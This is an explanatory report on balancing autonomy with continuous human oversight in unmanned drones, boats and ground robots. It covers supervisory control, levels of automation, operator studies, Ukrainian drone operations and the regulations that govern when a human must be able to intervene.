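# Autonomy and continuous human oversight in human-machine coagency for unmanned systems

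## What coagency means, and why operators want both autonomy and the option to intervene

An unmanned system consists of a vehicle with nobody aboard, its control station, its communications link and the people who operate it. The vehicle may be a quadcopter, a robot boat, a tracked ground robot or an aircraft with the wingspan of an airliner. Some vehicles need a pilot to control them from launch to recovery, while others can fly a route, find an object and return without further commands. Most fall between the two, with a person who sets the goal, watches progress and steps in when something goes wrong.

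Coagency means treating a person and a machine as one system pursuing a shared goal, with work and authority shared or passed between them as the situation changes. Operators want the vehicle to carry out its mission alone because people, time and radio bandwidth are scarce. They also want continuous oversight, the ability to observe the vehicle and change what it does at any point in the mission. Both wishes are reasonable, but they draw on the same limited human attention.

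### Supervisory control

The idea of directing a remote machine without steering it grew out of the delay that distance adds to remote control. Around 1945, at Argonne National Laboratory, the engineer Raymond Goertz built mechanical arms that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a shielded cell. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the arms' metal tapes and cables, and with closed-circuit television the operator could sit any distance away, as Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. But a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon and the same time to return, so an operator on earth would see the result of a hand movement more than two and a half seconds after making it.

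Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, inserted an artificial delay between an operator's control arm and the remote arm that copied it. Without instruction, most operators made a short movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then moved again. This strategy worked, and it was regular enough that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from trials with no delay. But the operator must wait out the full delay after each blind movement, which makes any intricate job very slow.

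*Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) considers how to design manipulators that could do complicated work on the moon on command from earth. To work around the communication delay, it gives the remote machine its own sensors and computer so that the machine can handle the fast part of the control. The human sends it goals and conditions, and it reports what it has done and where it is stuck. Sheridan notes that this arrangement is useful even without a delay, for instance when a grasped object begins to slip and the machine must react sooner than a distant human could.

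Engineers still use a definition of supervisory control that came from a 1983 workshop of nine specialists. In its strict sense, as given in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it from time to time, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. Sheridan and Hennessy compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. They also concluded that nobody can close such a system off completely, because the supervisor must remain able to set new subgoals, and that the system stays vulnerable to the supervisor's bad decisions even after it has removed most of the manual work.

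Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did much to found the field, divides the supervisor's job into five phases: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. As a hypothetical example, one operator has up to six drones searching a coastline for a missing kayaker.

Planning means deciding which stretch to search first, how low the drones may fly near houses and when to give up on a bay. Teaching means turning those decisions into something a computer can execute, such as search areas, altitude limits and the battery level at which a drone must turn back. Monitoring begins once the drones are flying. Each can search alone for about 200 seconds before it needs the operator, perhaps because it has found an orange shape it cannot classify. The operator then needs 40 seconds to understand that drone's situation and deal with it. Human-factors researchers call these periods the neglect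 time and the interaction time. Intervening means anything the operator does to change what happens, from ordering a second pass to flying a drone by hand under a cliff. Learning comes afterwards. Lobster buoys caused false detections all morning, so tomorrow's instructions should cover them.

In one version of Sheridan's list, diagnosis is a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This seems right for vehicles, since working out what went wrong can take longer than fixing it. For a designer, it is more useful to group the steps by when they happen. Planning, teaching and learning can happen largely before or after the flight. Monitoring and intervening need the operator's live attention and a working link, and nearly all the conflict between autonomy and oversight arises during these two steps.

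### In, on and out of the loop

Practitioners describe the human's position with three phrases. A human *in the loop* must act before the machine can proceed, either by doing the task or by approving what the machine proposes. A human *on the loop* watches the machine act on its own and can stop or correct it. When the human is *out of the loop*, the machine decides and acts, and nobody can review or reverse the decision in time.

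The loop terms are loose and become usable only when applied to one function at a time. Cook and Smallman (2013) did this in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, for a study funded by the US Office of Naval Research. They wrote a five-step scale and illustrated it with a single task, noticing a fault in a vehicle's engine or other systems. The last column below maps their steps onto the loop terms.

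| Step on the scale | Who notices that a reading is out of range | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Fully human | The operator watches every reading | In the loop, doing the task |
| Human delegated | The computer flags every abnormal reading; the operator sorts them | In the loop, sorting |
| Human supervised | The computer flags a selection; the operator approves or dismisses each | In the loop, by consent |
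| Nearly autonomous | The computer decides which readings matter; the operator has a limited time to dismiss an alert | On the loop, by veto |
| Fully autonomous | The computer decides; the operator cannot review | Out of the loop |

One drone can occupy several rows at once. It may stabilise its camera with nobody able to intervene, choose its route subject to a human veto, and wait for consent before it drops a life raft. The question of whether "the drone" has a human in the loop therefore has no single answer, and people who describe the same flight can disagree about it. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video of an experiment called Swarm Forge, in which one leader drone and three expendable attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator said the leader would identify what needed to be hit. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled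 AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reports that the software's maker, Auterion, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software. The two statements describe different human roles in targeting, the function that matters most, though both could be true if "identify" meant recognising a target that the operator had already chosen.

In human-factors research, "out of the loop" also describes an operator who has full formal authority to intervene but has lost track of what is happening. This can happen even when the interface formally keeps the operator on the loop.

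### Where the word coagency comes from

Coagency means that a human and a machine act jointly. Engineers long divided work between the two by listing what each does better and assigning tasks accordingly. By the late 1980s, Sheridan was already calling the framing of humans versus robots simplistic and self-defeating. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed a theory behind this objection in their 2005 book on joint cognitive systems, which treats the human and the machine as a single unit of analysis and asks how well that unit keeps control of its situation. They preferred "coagency" to "interaction", which suggested two separate parties, because it emphasized what the pair accomplishes.

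Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese systems engineer, applied the term to road traffic and driver assistance around 2010 and later to human-machine systems in general. His work since the early 1990s on automation whose degree changes with the circumstances influenced what he meant by it. He used "coagency" to describe humans and capable machines cooperating in a way that fits the situation, so the right division of labour can change from one minute to the next. His usage also allowed a machine to take authority in some emergencies, which many designers had ruled out on principle.

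Coagency implies that a design should be judged by testing the operator and machine together. A better autopilot can make the overall system worse if it leaves the operator slower to understand a fault, and testing the autopilot alone will not reveal this.

### What operators hope to save

The reason armed forces give most often for wanting autonomy is a shortage of people. The former television producer Pavlo Yelizarov created Lasar's Group, a drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, after February 2022, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Given the choice of a drone or a tank* (2026). Its members told the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) that they had gone public because they needed recruits and money to grow. A heavy bomber drone's target can lie 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way, so a pilot who flies the drone by hand spends over 50 minutes in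 transit for a few minutes of work above the target. A mass raid flown this way needs a pilot for every aircraft.

The group now uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, as Euromaidan Press reported in *One pilot, five bombers* in August 2026. The bombers fly the route themselves, and the pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike before moving to the next. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the attack but mostly absent from it during the transit. The account draws on Ukrainian developers and units, and it gives no figures for failed strikes and doesn't explain what happens when two bombers reach their targets together. Still, it shows an army under pressure choosing to automate the long transit and keep a human for the strike. As recently as January, Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) had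 cited Ukrainian units as the example of troops who operate one drone at a time, a practice that American commanders could not feasibly copy.

Tedium is a related reason for wanting autonomy, and it applies well beyond combat. One Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering, sells modules that let a small quadcopter fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. Its chief executive estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the present need for autonomy, which is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in the claim. The Army is testing commercial self-driving cars and vans at two American bases, aiming to replace some of the Defense Department's more than 150,000 non-tactical vehicles. An Army official quoted in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) wants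 soldiers to spend less time driving water and rations around the post.

Operators also want autonomy because of speed and poor links. Nobody can steer three attack drones by hand so that they strike three tanks almost simultaneously. A vehicle that needs a continuous command signal is useless wherever hills or jamming block that signal. Ukrainian ground robots made by DevDroid now cross short stretches without a link on their own, and then the operator takes control again. The stretches are short because a cratered dirt road has none of the markings that a car's autopilot relies on.

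These savings are not guaranteed. Yevhen Lesin, an officer of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned in the same Euromaidan Press article that automated launch of interceptors from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people. Cook and Smallman recall that earlier American attempts to give one crew several Predator aircraft had limited success.

### What operators keep a human for

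In 2012, in one of the more careful studies of operators' own views, Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned aircraft and boats. Of these, 22 had worked as vehicle operators, 19 as sensor operators and 11 as mission commanders, many in more than one role. Six helped to draw up a chart of the tasks in a mission, sorted into monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. Thirteen more, all from one commercial drone company, coloured in the chart twice, first to show who did each task at the time and then to show who should do it about twenty years later, when one person would manage several vehicles on several missions.

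The thirteen participants rated the great majority of tasks at the time as fully human, including all of the mission commander's. Automation was limited to functions such as stabilising cameras and sorting some alerts. They wanted much more automation in the future, especially for detecting and assessing problems with vehicles and sensors, but they wanted humans to keep a larger role in choosing a course of action and in most of the mission commander's work. They also wanted more human involvement or approval as events became more critical.

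Complaints from the interviews help explain why operators wanted automated detection. "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds," one expert said. Operators wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to remember what a reading had been an hour before. Pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American military drone, received the same alert for being off their assigned altitude whether or not the aircraft was going to correct itself, and had to search other displays to find out which. Operators in this position wanted automation to detect and explain problems, and asked much less for it to make decisions.

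The second colouring is good evidence of which kinds of task experienced operators would give up first, but only weak evidence that they would insist on a human whatever the machine could do. The interviewers told the thirteen experts that a human supervisor would always be critical, so the study could not have found a wish to do without one. They also gave the experts criteria for the allocation, including whether failure could cause death or injury, so it is unsurprising that the experts reserved more for humans as the stakes rose. The experts all worked for the same firm and discussed their answers as a group.

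Cook and Smallman put to their experts the argument that a human is needed because events will arise that even the best automation cannot handle. The National Research Council's earlier *Telerobotics* (1995) explains that people stay in control of remote robots because robots "are not that capable", especially in unstructured surroundings. Improvements in the machines weaken this second argument faster than the first, because a designer cannot write instructions or collect test cases for a situation that nobody has imagined. On the coastline, for example, a drone that reliably recognises people in the water may be unable to interpret a swimmer who is waving it away.

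A more common reason for wanting the option to intervene is probably to correct ordinary errors. The machine may mark a buoy as a kayaker, or the operator may enter the wrong search area, and someone has to be able to fix the mistake before the battery runs out. An organisation that is responsible for what its vehicle does will also want a person who could have prevented it.

Trust also matters, though the best-known experiments on it did not involve vehicles. In work published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast results such as students' test scores, and let them choose between their own judgement and a statistical model they knew was imperfect. Participants chose the model considerably more often when they could modify its forecasts, and it hardly mattered how large a change they could make.

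Part of this should carry over to drones. Operators will probably accept an imperfect search pattern more readily if they can shift it even slightly, and designers probably need not offer full manual control to win that acceptance. The comparison goes no further, because a forecaster can adjust a number at leisure before it is used, whereas a drone operator has to notice an error in a moving vehicle while monitoring several others over a link that may fail. The experiments measured willingness to use an algorithm and the accuracy of the resulting forecasts, but not whether people use an override well under pressure. An override might therefore reassure operators without helping them.

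A current American programme seeks both autonomy and the option to intervene. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in offering up to $100 million in prizes for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns spoken or typed orders in plain language into detailed commands for a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. An operator might tell it to hold the vehicles in place and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. According to Breaking Defense, the software must handle intermittent connections and adapt its plan without requesting new instructions.

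Yet in the launch announcement from DIU (2026), the general in charge of the warfare group, Frank Donovan, required that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". The guidance to companies also requires displays to show the true state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Donovan's demand is sensible but cannot always be met, because when the link is broken the display can only estimate what the vehicles are probably doing. The Pentagon announced progress in November (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026) and will publish results when the challenge ends. Until then, the Orchestrator is evidence of what commanders want, but not that it is achievable.

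### Where the two wishes collide

Oversight uses the attention, time and bandwidth that autonomy was meant to save. The Ukrainian raids are the clearest example. If the pilot had to watch each bomber throughout its 25-minute flight to the target, the software would still steer, but five bombers would again need close to five pilots, and each bomber would need a video link for the whole route.

In the coastline search, even light supervision, far short of continuous watching, reduces the number of drones one operator can handle. A drone that works alone for 200 seconds and then needs the operator for 40 seconds has a 240-second cycle. Four drones take up 160 seconds of the operator's time per cycle, leaving 80 free. If the operator also glances at each drone for five seconds every minute between requests, that adds three glances per drone per cycle, or 60 seconds for all four, and leaves only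 20 seconds free. With five drones, the requests alone would still fit, at 200 seconds, but the glances bring the total to 275 seconds of work in a 240-second cycle.

Autonomy also leaves operators less prepared to take over. The longer a vehicle manages alone, the less its operator knows about what it has been doing, and the less often the operator practises the skills needed to take control. A pilot who joins a bomber for the last few minutes has not felt the wind on the way in, and one who never flies the transit will be rusty when the route software fails. More automation does not obviously help because, as Cook and Smallman point out, somebody must also monitor any program that monitors the automation.

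Being able to intervene is therefore different from being ready to intervene, and a designer has to provide for both. A button on the screen is an easy way to let the operator intervene, but staying ready takes time on every mission, including the many on which nothing goes wrong. In the coastline search, the operator may be able to open any drone's camera at any moment, which meets the definition of continuous oversight, but during each 40-second exchange with one drone, the operator isn't watching any of the others.

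## What the rules require a human to be able to do

Most rules for unmanned vehicles cover whether a person can intervene and who is accountable if something goes wrong, but few cover whether that person will be ready to intervene. Designers have to look for what a rule leaves open as well as what it forbids, because they will have to decide those open points themselves.

### One pilot for each small drone

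Part 107 of the US aviation regulations covers most drones under 55 pounds that people fly for work. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and must be able to direct the drone to keep it within the rules. Throughout the flight, either the people flying the drone or a visual observer must watch it with the naked eye. Nobody may fly, command or observe more than one drone at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, starts from this limit in discussing larger teams of aircraft.

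The limit is the same however much a drone can do for itself. In the coastline search for the missing kayaker, six drones would need six pilots, although each can search alone for 200 seconds at a time. The organisation would need waivers from both requirements to put one person in charge of all six and let them fly out of sight. Waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) have become common. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the American trade association for unmanned vehicles, counted more than 657 active waivers in mid-2025, 88 percent more than a year earlier. According to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, one pipeline operator has to manage 20 such waivers to keep its inspections running.

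### The proposed American rule without a pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants to replace these waivers with a general rule, Part 108, for low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight. Its proposal, published on 7 August 2025, replaces the pilot with two new roles (FAA, 2025). The operations supervisor is a manager with final authority over the safety and security of all the organisation's flights. The flight coordinator oversees the aircraft directly and, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, would intervene "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

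The coordinator could not fly a drone by hand. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the passage of the proposal that rules out joysticks, yokes, throttles and rudder pedals. Buttons, knobs and touchscreens would be allowed, but only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading", which the FAA calls simplified user interaction. On the coastline, the coordinator could order a drone to climb or turn back towards an orange shape, but could not steer it by hand under a cliff.

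Many operators objected to this. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's review of the public comments, reports their argument that the restriction removes human intervention as a safety backstop and would ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. The second point seems right, but the first depends on what has failed. If a healthy drone is flying the wrong way, a new heading corrects it about as well as a joystick would, and a coordinator with five other drones to watch may make fewer mistakes by entering a heading. But if the software that turns headings into movement has failed, the coordinator has no other way to steer the drone. The proposal relies on the aircraft's automation in that case, requiring it to keep the aircraft stable in both normal and abnormal conditions.

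The proposed Part 108 rule would also rely on the aircraft to avoid collisions. Drones would have to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position, whereas Part 107 relies on a person watching the sky. In some places, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft.

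The proposed rules may not require anyone to watch the flight. The fact sheet lists the flight coordinator as a required position for operators that hold a certificate, the authorisation for higher-risk flights. DroneXL, however, reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one. A drone could then fly with no human monitoring it if the manufacturer designed it that way and the FAA accepted the design. If DroneXL is right, the manufacturer would make the most important decision about oversight. A designer should not rely on either reading until the final text appears.

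The proposal does not specify how many aircraft one coordinator may watch. *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a lawyer's summary (Nilsson, 2025), cites a proposed section that would bar coordinators from having more aircraft than they can manage safely, in emergencies as well as in normal flight. The manufacturer would publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its manual, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. The proposal also limits how many aircraft an organisation may operate, to 100 under a package delivery permit and 25 under an aerial surveying permit, but these limits do not show how many one person can handle. AUVSI broadly supports the proposal and likes its clear lines of accountability, but complained of potential confusion about the number of aircraft per supervisor.

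The emergency condition could be demanding. One operator can comfortably handle four coastline drones when their requests are ordinary and come one at a time. If the wind rises and all four need help at once, the last waits two minutes for the operator's attention. A manufacturer that calculated its ratio of drones to operators from average workload would miss this delay.

Responsibility would move from the pilot to the company. The FAA reasons that technology increasingly keeps these flights safe, so the organisation that buys, maintains and staffs the system should be responsible for it. The company would have to make sure its people are competent. A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience on the make and model within the past 12 months, and could work no more than 14 hours a day or 50 hours a week.

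Part 108 was still not law in early December 2026. Ryan reported on 3 December that the final rule had been under review since 10 July at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations, and that the statutory deadline was 7 December. The FAA had reopened public comment in January, but only on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft electronically visible to each other. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) explains that more than half of about 3,100 earlier comments had discussed right of way. The FAA did not reopen comment on the coordinator's role, so that role may remain much as proposed.

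### Europe defines autonomy by the power to intervene

The European Union's Regulation 2019/947 defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This definition applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is. A drone that plans its own route, searches a bay and lands by itself counts as automatic if a pilot can step in, while a much simpler drone that follows a fixed route and accepts no commands after launch counts as autonomous.

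The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, defines the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft flying automatically as the person who monitors its course and remains able to change that course at any time. This is close to the definition of continuous oversight, and it makes monitoring part of the pilot's job.

European law does not always require a human to be able to intervene in a drone's flight. In the "open" category, which covers the lowest-risk flights and needs no advance permission, the pilot must be able to control the aircraft except when the link fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore treats autonomous drones as barred from this category. The regulation does allow autonomous operation in the riskier "specific" category, where flights usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The operator must then ensure that a person or system properly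 covers the pilot's tasks in every phase of the flight, and a designer who wants to remove human intervention must show how each task is covered.

The agency's guidance adds that a drone doesn't become autonomous merely because it has lost its link or is carrying out an emergency procedure. Otherwise, any radio failure would make a lawful flight unlawful. The guidance also means that the pilot's ability to change course "at any time" has an exception in the situations where the pilot may most want to use it. Regulation 2019/947 sets no general number of aircraft per pilot and leaves that to the authorisation.

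International standards are stricter about the pilot, but they cover a narrower group of aircraft. Under Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, an aircraft may fly over another country without a pilot only with that country's special authorisation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards cover remotely piloted aircraft, mostly large ones that share airspace with airliners, and the main package applies from 26 November 2026. ICAO's manual on these aircraft describes an autonomous aircraft as one that does not allow the pilot to intervene in managing the flight, so the standards do not cover autonomous aircraft. Every flight under these standards has a remote pilot in command, who is responsible for it even when somebody else, or the autopilot, is handling the controls.

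### A master who may be ashore

The international collision regulations require every vessel at sea to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones feeding a control room ashore can count as "sight and hearing". Until governments settle this, a designer who replaces the human lookout with software takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

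The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, has been writing a code for ships that sail autonomously or under remote control. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory version is due for adoption by July 2030 and would take effect in January 2032. Until then, binding duties come from older conventions and the country whose flag the ship flies.

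In 2023, an IMO working group agreed on the main principles for the human role in autonomous shipping. Every ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board, but should have the means to intervene when necessary. Several remote operations centres may be responsible for a ship during a voyage, but only one at a time. The principles define who is in charge more clearly than what that person must be doing. They set no limit on the number of ships per master, and they leave the master to work out when intervention is necessary. A cargo ship may take several minutes to stop, so a master who notices a danger late may be unable to avoid a collision even with the means to intervene.

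### Human judgment over weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require an operator to approve each strike or watch the weapon continuously. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons if they are tested and, in most cases, if senior officials approve them before development and again before fielding.

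In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, the US government said that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the function within one weapon. It also said that judgment need not mean manual control. A commander may exercise it beforehand by choosing where, when and against what to release the weapon. This flexibility is useful in practice because a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But "appropriate" is too vague for a designer to test a system against. Many governments and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which is disputed and does not appear in the directive.

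The more concrete parts of the directive require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further instructions. Its interface must be understandable to trained operators and show the system's state. For operator-supervised autonomous weapons, the human must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a performance requirement, because an override that works too late fails it, though the directive gives no figure for unacceptable damage.

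The classification of the drones in the Swarm Forge demonstration depends on who chose the three tanks, which viewers could not tell from the video. If a human operator designated the tanks, as Auterion said, the drones were probably semi-autonomous, the directive's term for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. If the leader drone had chosen them, the swarm would have been an autonomous weapon and subject to stricter review.

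No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, published that month by The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish between fighters and civilians.

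### How the texts compare

| Text | Must someone watch continuously? | Must someone be able to intervene? | Vehicles per person | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | Yes, by eye, unless waived | Yes | One, unless waived | Remote pilot in command |
| Proposed US Part 108 | Unclear; may depend on the manufacturer | Yes where there is a coordinator, by simple commands | No fixed number; as many as is safe, within the manufacturer's ratio | The operating company, through its supervisor |
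| EU Regulation 2019/947 | Yes, unless authorised as autonomous | Yes, with the same exception | No general number | Operator and remote pilot |
| ICAO standards | The pilot must manage the flight | Yes | No number in the definitions | Remote pilot in command |
| IMO principles of 2023 | Not stated; the older lookout duty still applies | Yes, "when necessary" | No number | The master |
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | For operator-supervised weapons | No number | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |

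Only Part 107 sets a vehicle limit that an inspector could check by counting. The newer texts replace such limits with a judgement about safety. This suits machines of very different ability, but somebody has to produce the evidence. Under Part 108 that would largely be the manufacturer, which also profits from a high ratio of vehicles to operators. FAA review offers some protection, provided the agency asks how the manufacturer arrived at its figure.

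None of the texts sets a general time limit for human intervention. ICAO's standards come closest, because they treat the link as lost once it has been too poor for too long for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in good time. Engineers can measure the period after which the system must declare the link lost, but this period applies only to the radio link and doesn't account for a pilot who is looking at another screen.

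The coastline search shows how large the gap can be. If a drone flying at 15 metres per second turns towards a crowded beach just as the operator begins a 40-second exchange with another drone, it travels 600 metres before the operator is free to look at it. If two such exchanges come first, it travels 1.2 kilometres. Throughout, the operator has a working link and a button that would turn the drone round, so the system satisfies a rule that requires only the ability to intervene.

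The rules specify even less about how well a person must intervene. According to the FAA, Part 107 pilots take a knowledge test but no test of flying skill. The proposed Part 108 would require coordinators to have five hours of recent experience with the aircraft, but they could complete those hours without handling an emergency.

A designer therefore has to supply the missing requirement, one hazard at a time. For an intervention to work,

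$$t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{command} + t_{link} + t_{vehicle} < t_{harm}$$

where the terms on the left are the times the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it and give a command, the time the link needs to carry that command, and the time the vehicle needs to respond. The term on the right is the time from the start of the problem until harm can no longer be prevented. If the beach is 300 metres away, the drone arrives in 20 seconds, and an operator in the middle of a 40-second exchange cannot stop it. The drone then needs a boundary that it enforces itself, whatever power to intervene the law gives the operator.

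## Deciding what to delegate and on what terms

Delegation means giving a machine a task and the limits within which it may decide how to do it. For example, a designer who gives a drone a boundary to enforce by itself has delegated one decision and set its terms. The terms must differ between functions, because a drone that chooses sensible routes may still mistake a buoy for a swimmer.

The designer first lists everything that a person or machine must do during the mission. For the coastline search, the list includes choosing each drone's route, avoiding masts and cliffs, spotting objects in the water, classifying them, dropping a float to a person in trouble and turning back before the battery runs out. "Search the bay" is too coarse an entry because it covers choosing a route, recognising a person and giving up the search, and the designer may want to delegate only the route. The designer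 then splits each function into sensing, analysis, decision and action, and sets a degree of automation for each part.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared what people and machines each do better. According to the report, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, generalising from cases and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine, calculating and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the Fitts list assigns each function to whichever does it better.

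This list settles the easy cases. The drone should hold its own altitude in a gusty wind, and a person should decide when to call off the search. Classifying a sighting is harder to assign. Software can examine every frame from six cameras without tiring, but a person checking a single doubtful frame is less likely to mistake a lobster buoy for a swimmer's head. Giving the whole function to either one wastes what the other could add. The list also goes out of date as machines improve. No machine could recognise a swimmer in a picture in 1951, but drones now attempt it in flight.

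### Ten levels for one decision

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between human and machine control with a scale. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), they were studying remotely operated underwater robots and knew that nobody could yet build a robot to do such demanding work alone. Intermediate levels offered some of the benefits of autonomy without requiring full autonomy. The table gives the scale in its usual shortened form and applies it to one decision, which bay a drone should search next.

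| Level | What the computer does | On the coastline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator picks a bay from the chart |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | It lists every unsearched bay |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It lists the three most promising |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the north bay |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves | The drone goes once the operator agrees |
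| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | The drone goes after 15 seconds unless the operator objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The drone goes and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The operator must open a log to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | The software judges whether the move is worth reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | The drone goes and accepts no objection |

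Level 5 is consent and level 6 is veto. They differ most when a busy operator does not answer.

Sheridan and Verplank wrote the scale for "a single elemental decisive step". Other engineers later applied it to whole vehicles and missions, but it doesn't fit these because one drone can be at several levels at once. Sheridan remarked that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

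### Four stages within a function

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the scale more precise by dividing a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation. When a drone passes an orange shape in the water, it can point its camera and record without asking anyone. Its software can compare the shape with known images and attach a confidence score. The operator may still decide whether the shape is the kayaker, and the drone can then circle the spot by itself.

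A designer choosing levels of automation first considers how the automation would affect the operator's workload, awareness, skills and readiness to check the machine's work, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Parasuraman and his co-authors concluded that designers could often automate the acquisition and analysis of information heavily, but should be more cautious about automating decisions and actions when errors could do serious harm.

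Practitioners seem to find this mixing of levels natural. In *Designing by Degree*, a study based on an uncrewed naval vessel, experts in the field assessed three designs. The operator delegated tasks at a uniform level in the first and goals at a uniform level in the second, while the third used different levels at different stages of a decision. The experts thought the mixed design best matched the operational, regulatory and technical realities. They were only judging designs, so their preference is not evidence that crews perform better with the mixed one.

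### What a level leaves out

The main objection to levels of autonomy is that they describe who does a task but not how the parties depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues point out that a party who only collects the options can hold more power than the party who chooses among them, if the chooser has no other way to find out what the options are.

The coastline search shows how this could happen. Four drones, each on a 240-second cycle, send the operator 60 requests an hour, which take 40 minutes to answer. Suppose every request is a sighting, and new software silently dismisses half of them as buoys. The operator saves 20 minutes an hour and still approves every sighting that appears on the screen, so the decision stage remains at level 5. But automating the analysis has also given the software part of the decision, because the operator will never see the picture of the kayaker if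 the software wrongly dismisses it.

Johnson and colleagues also separate two meanings of autonomy that a single autonomy level combines. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do something without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A drone that can search a bay unaided but starts only when ordered is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on how broadly one defines its task. Some robot cars in the Urban Challenge, a race organised by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, could follow a road but not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous on the full course but would have been fully autonomous on a road without traffic.

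Another objection is that Sheridan and Verplank's original table lists no function for stopping the computer, even though at level 6 the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Johnson and colleagues suggest that the omission comes from treating work as a sequence of steps, when in practice the human has to watch and assess while the computer acts.

Some of these criticisms do not apply to the original scale, which ran to three pages and showed the human's and the computer's functions side by side, with arrows between them. The ten-line version that engineers copied left out much of that detail. A level is still a convenient way to record what a designer has decided about one step, and regulators and trainers will want that record. But levels are a poor way to make the decision, because they do not show what the human and the computer will need from each other.

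### Coactive design

Coactive design is an engineering method that begins with those needs. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) wanted robots to behave less like remote-controlled tools or independent automatons and more like teammates who rely on one another. They developed the method separately from Inagaki's work on coagency, though both approaches treat human and machine as one working system.

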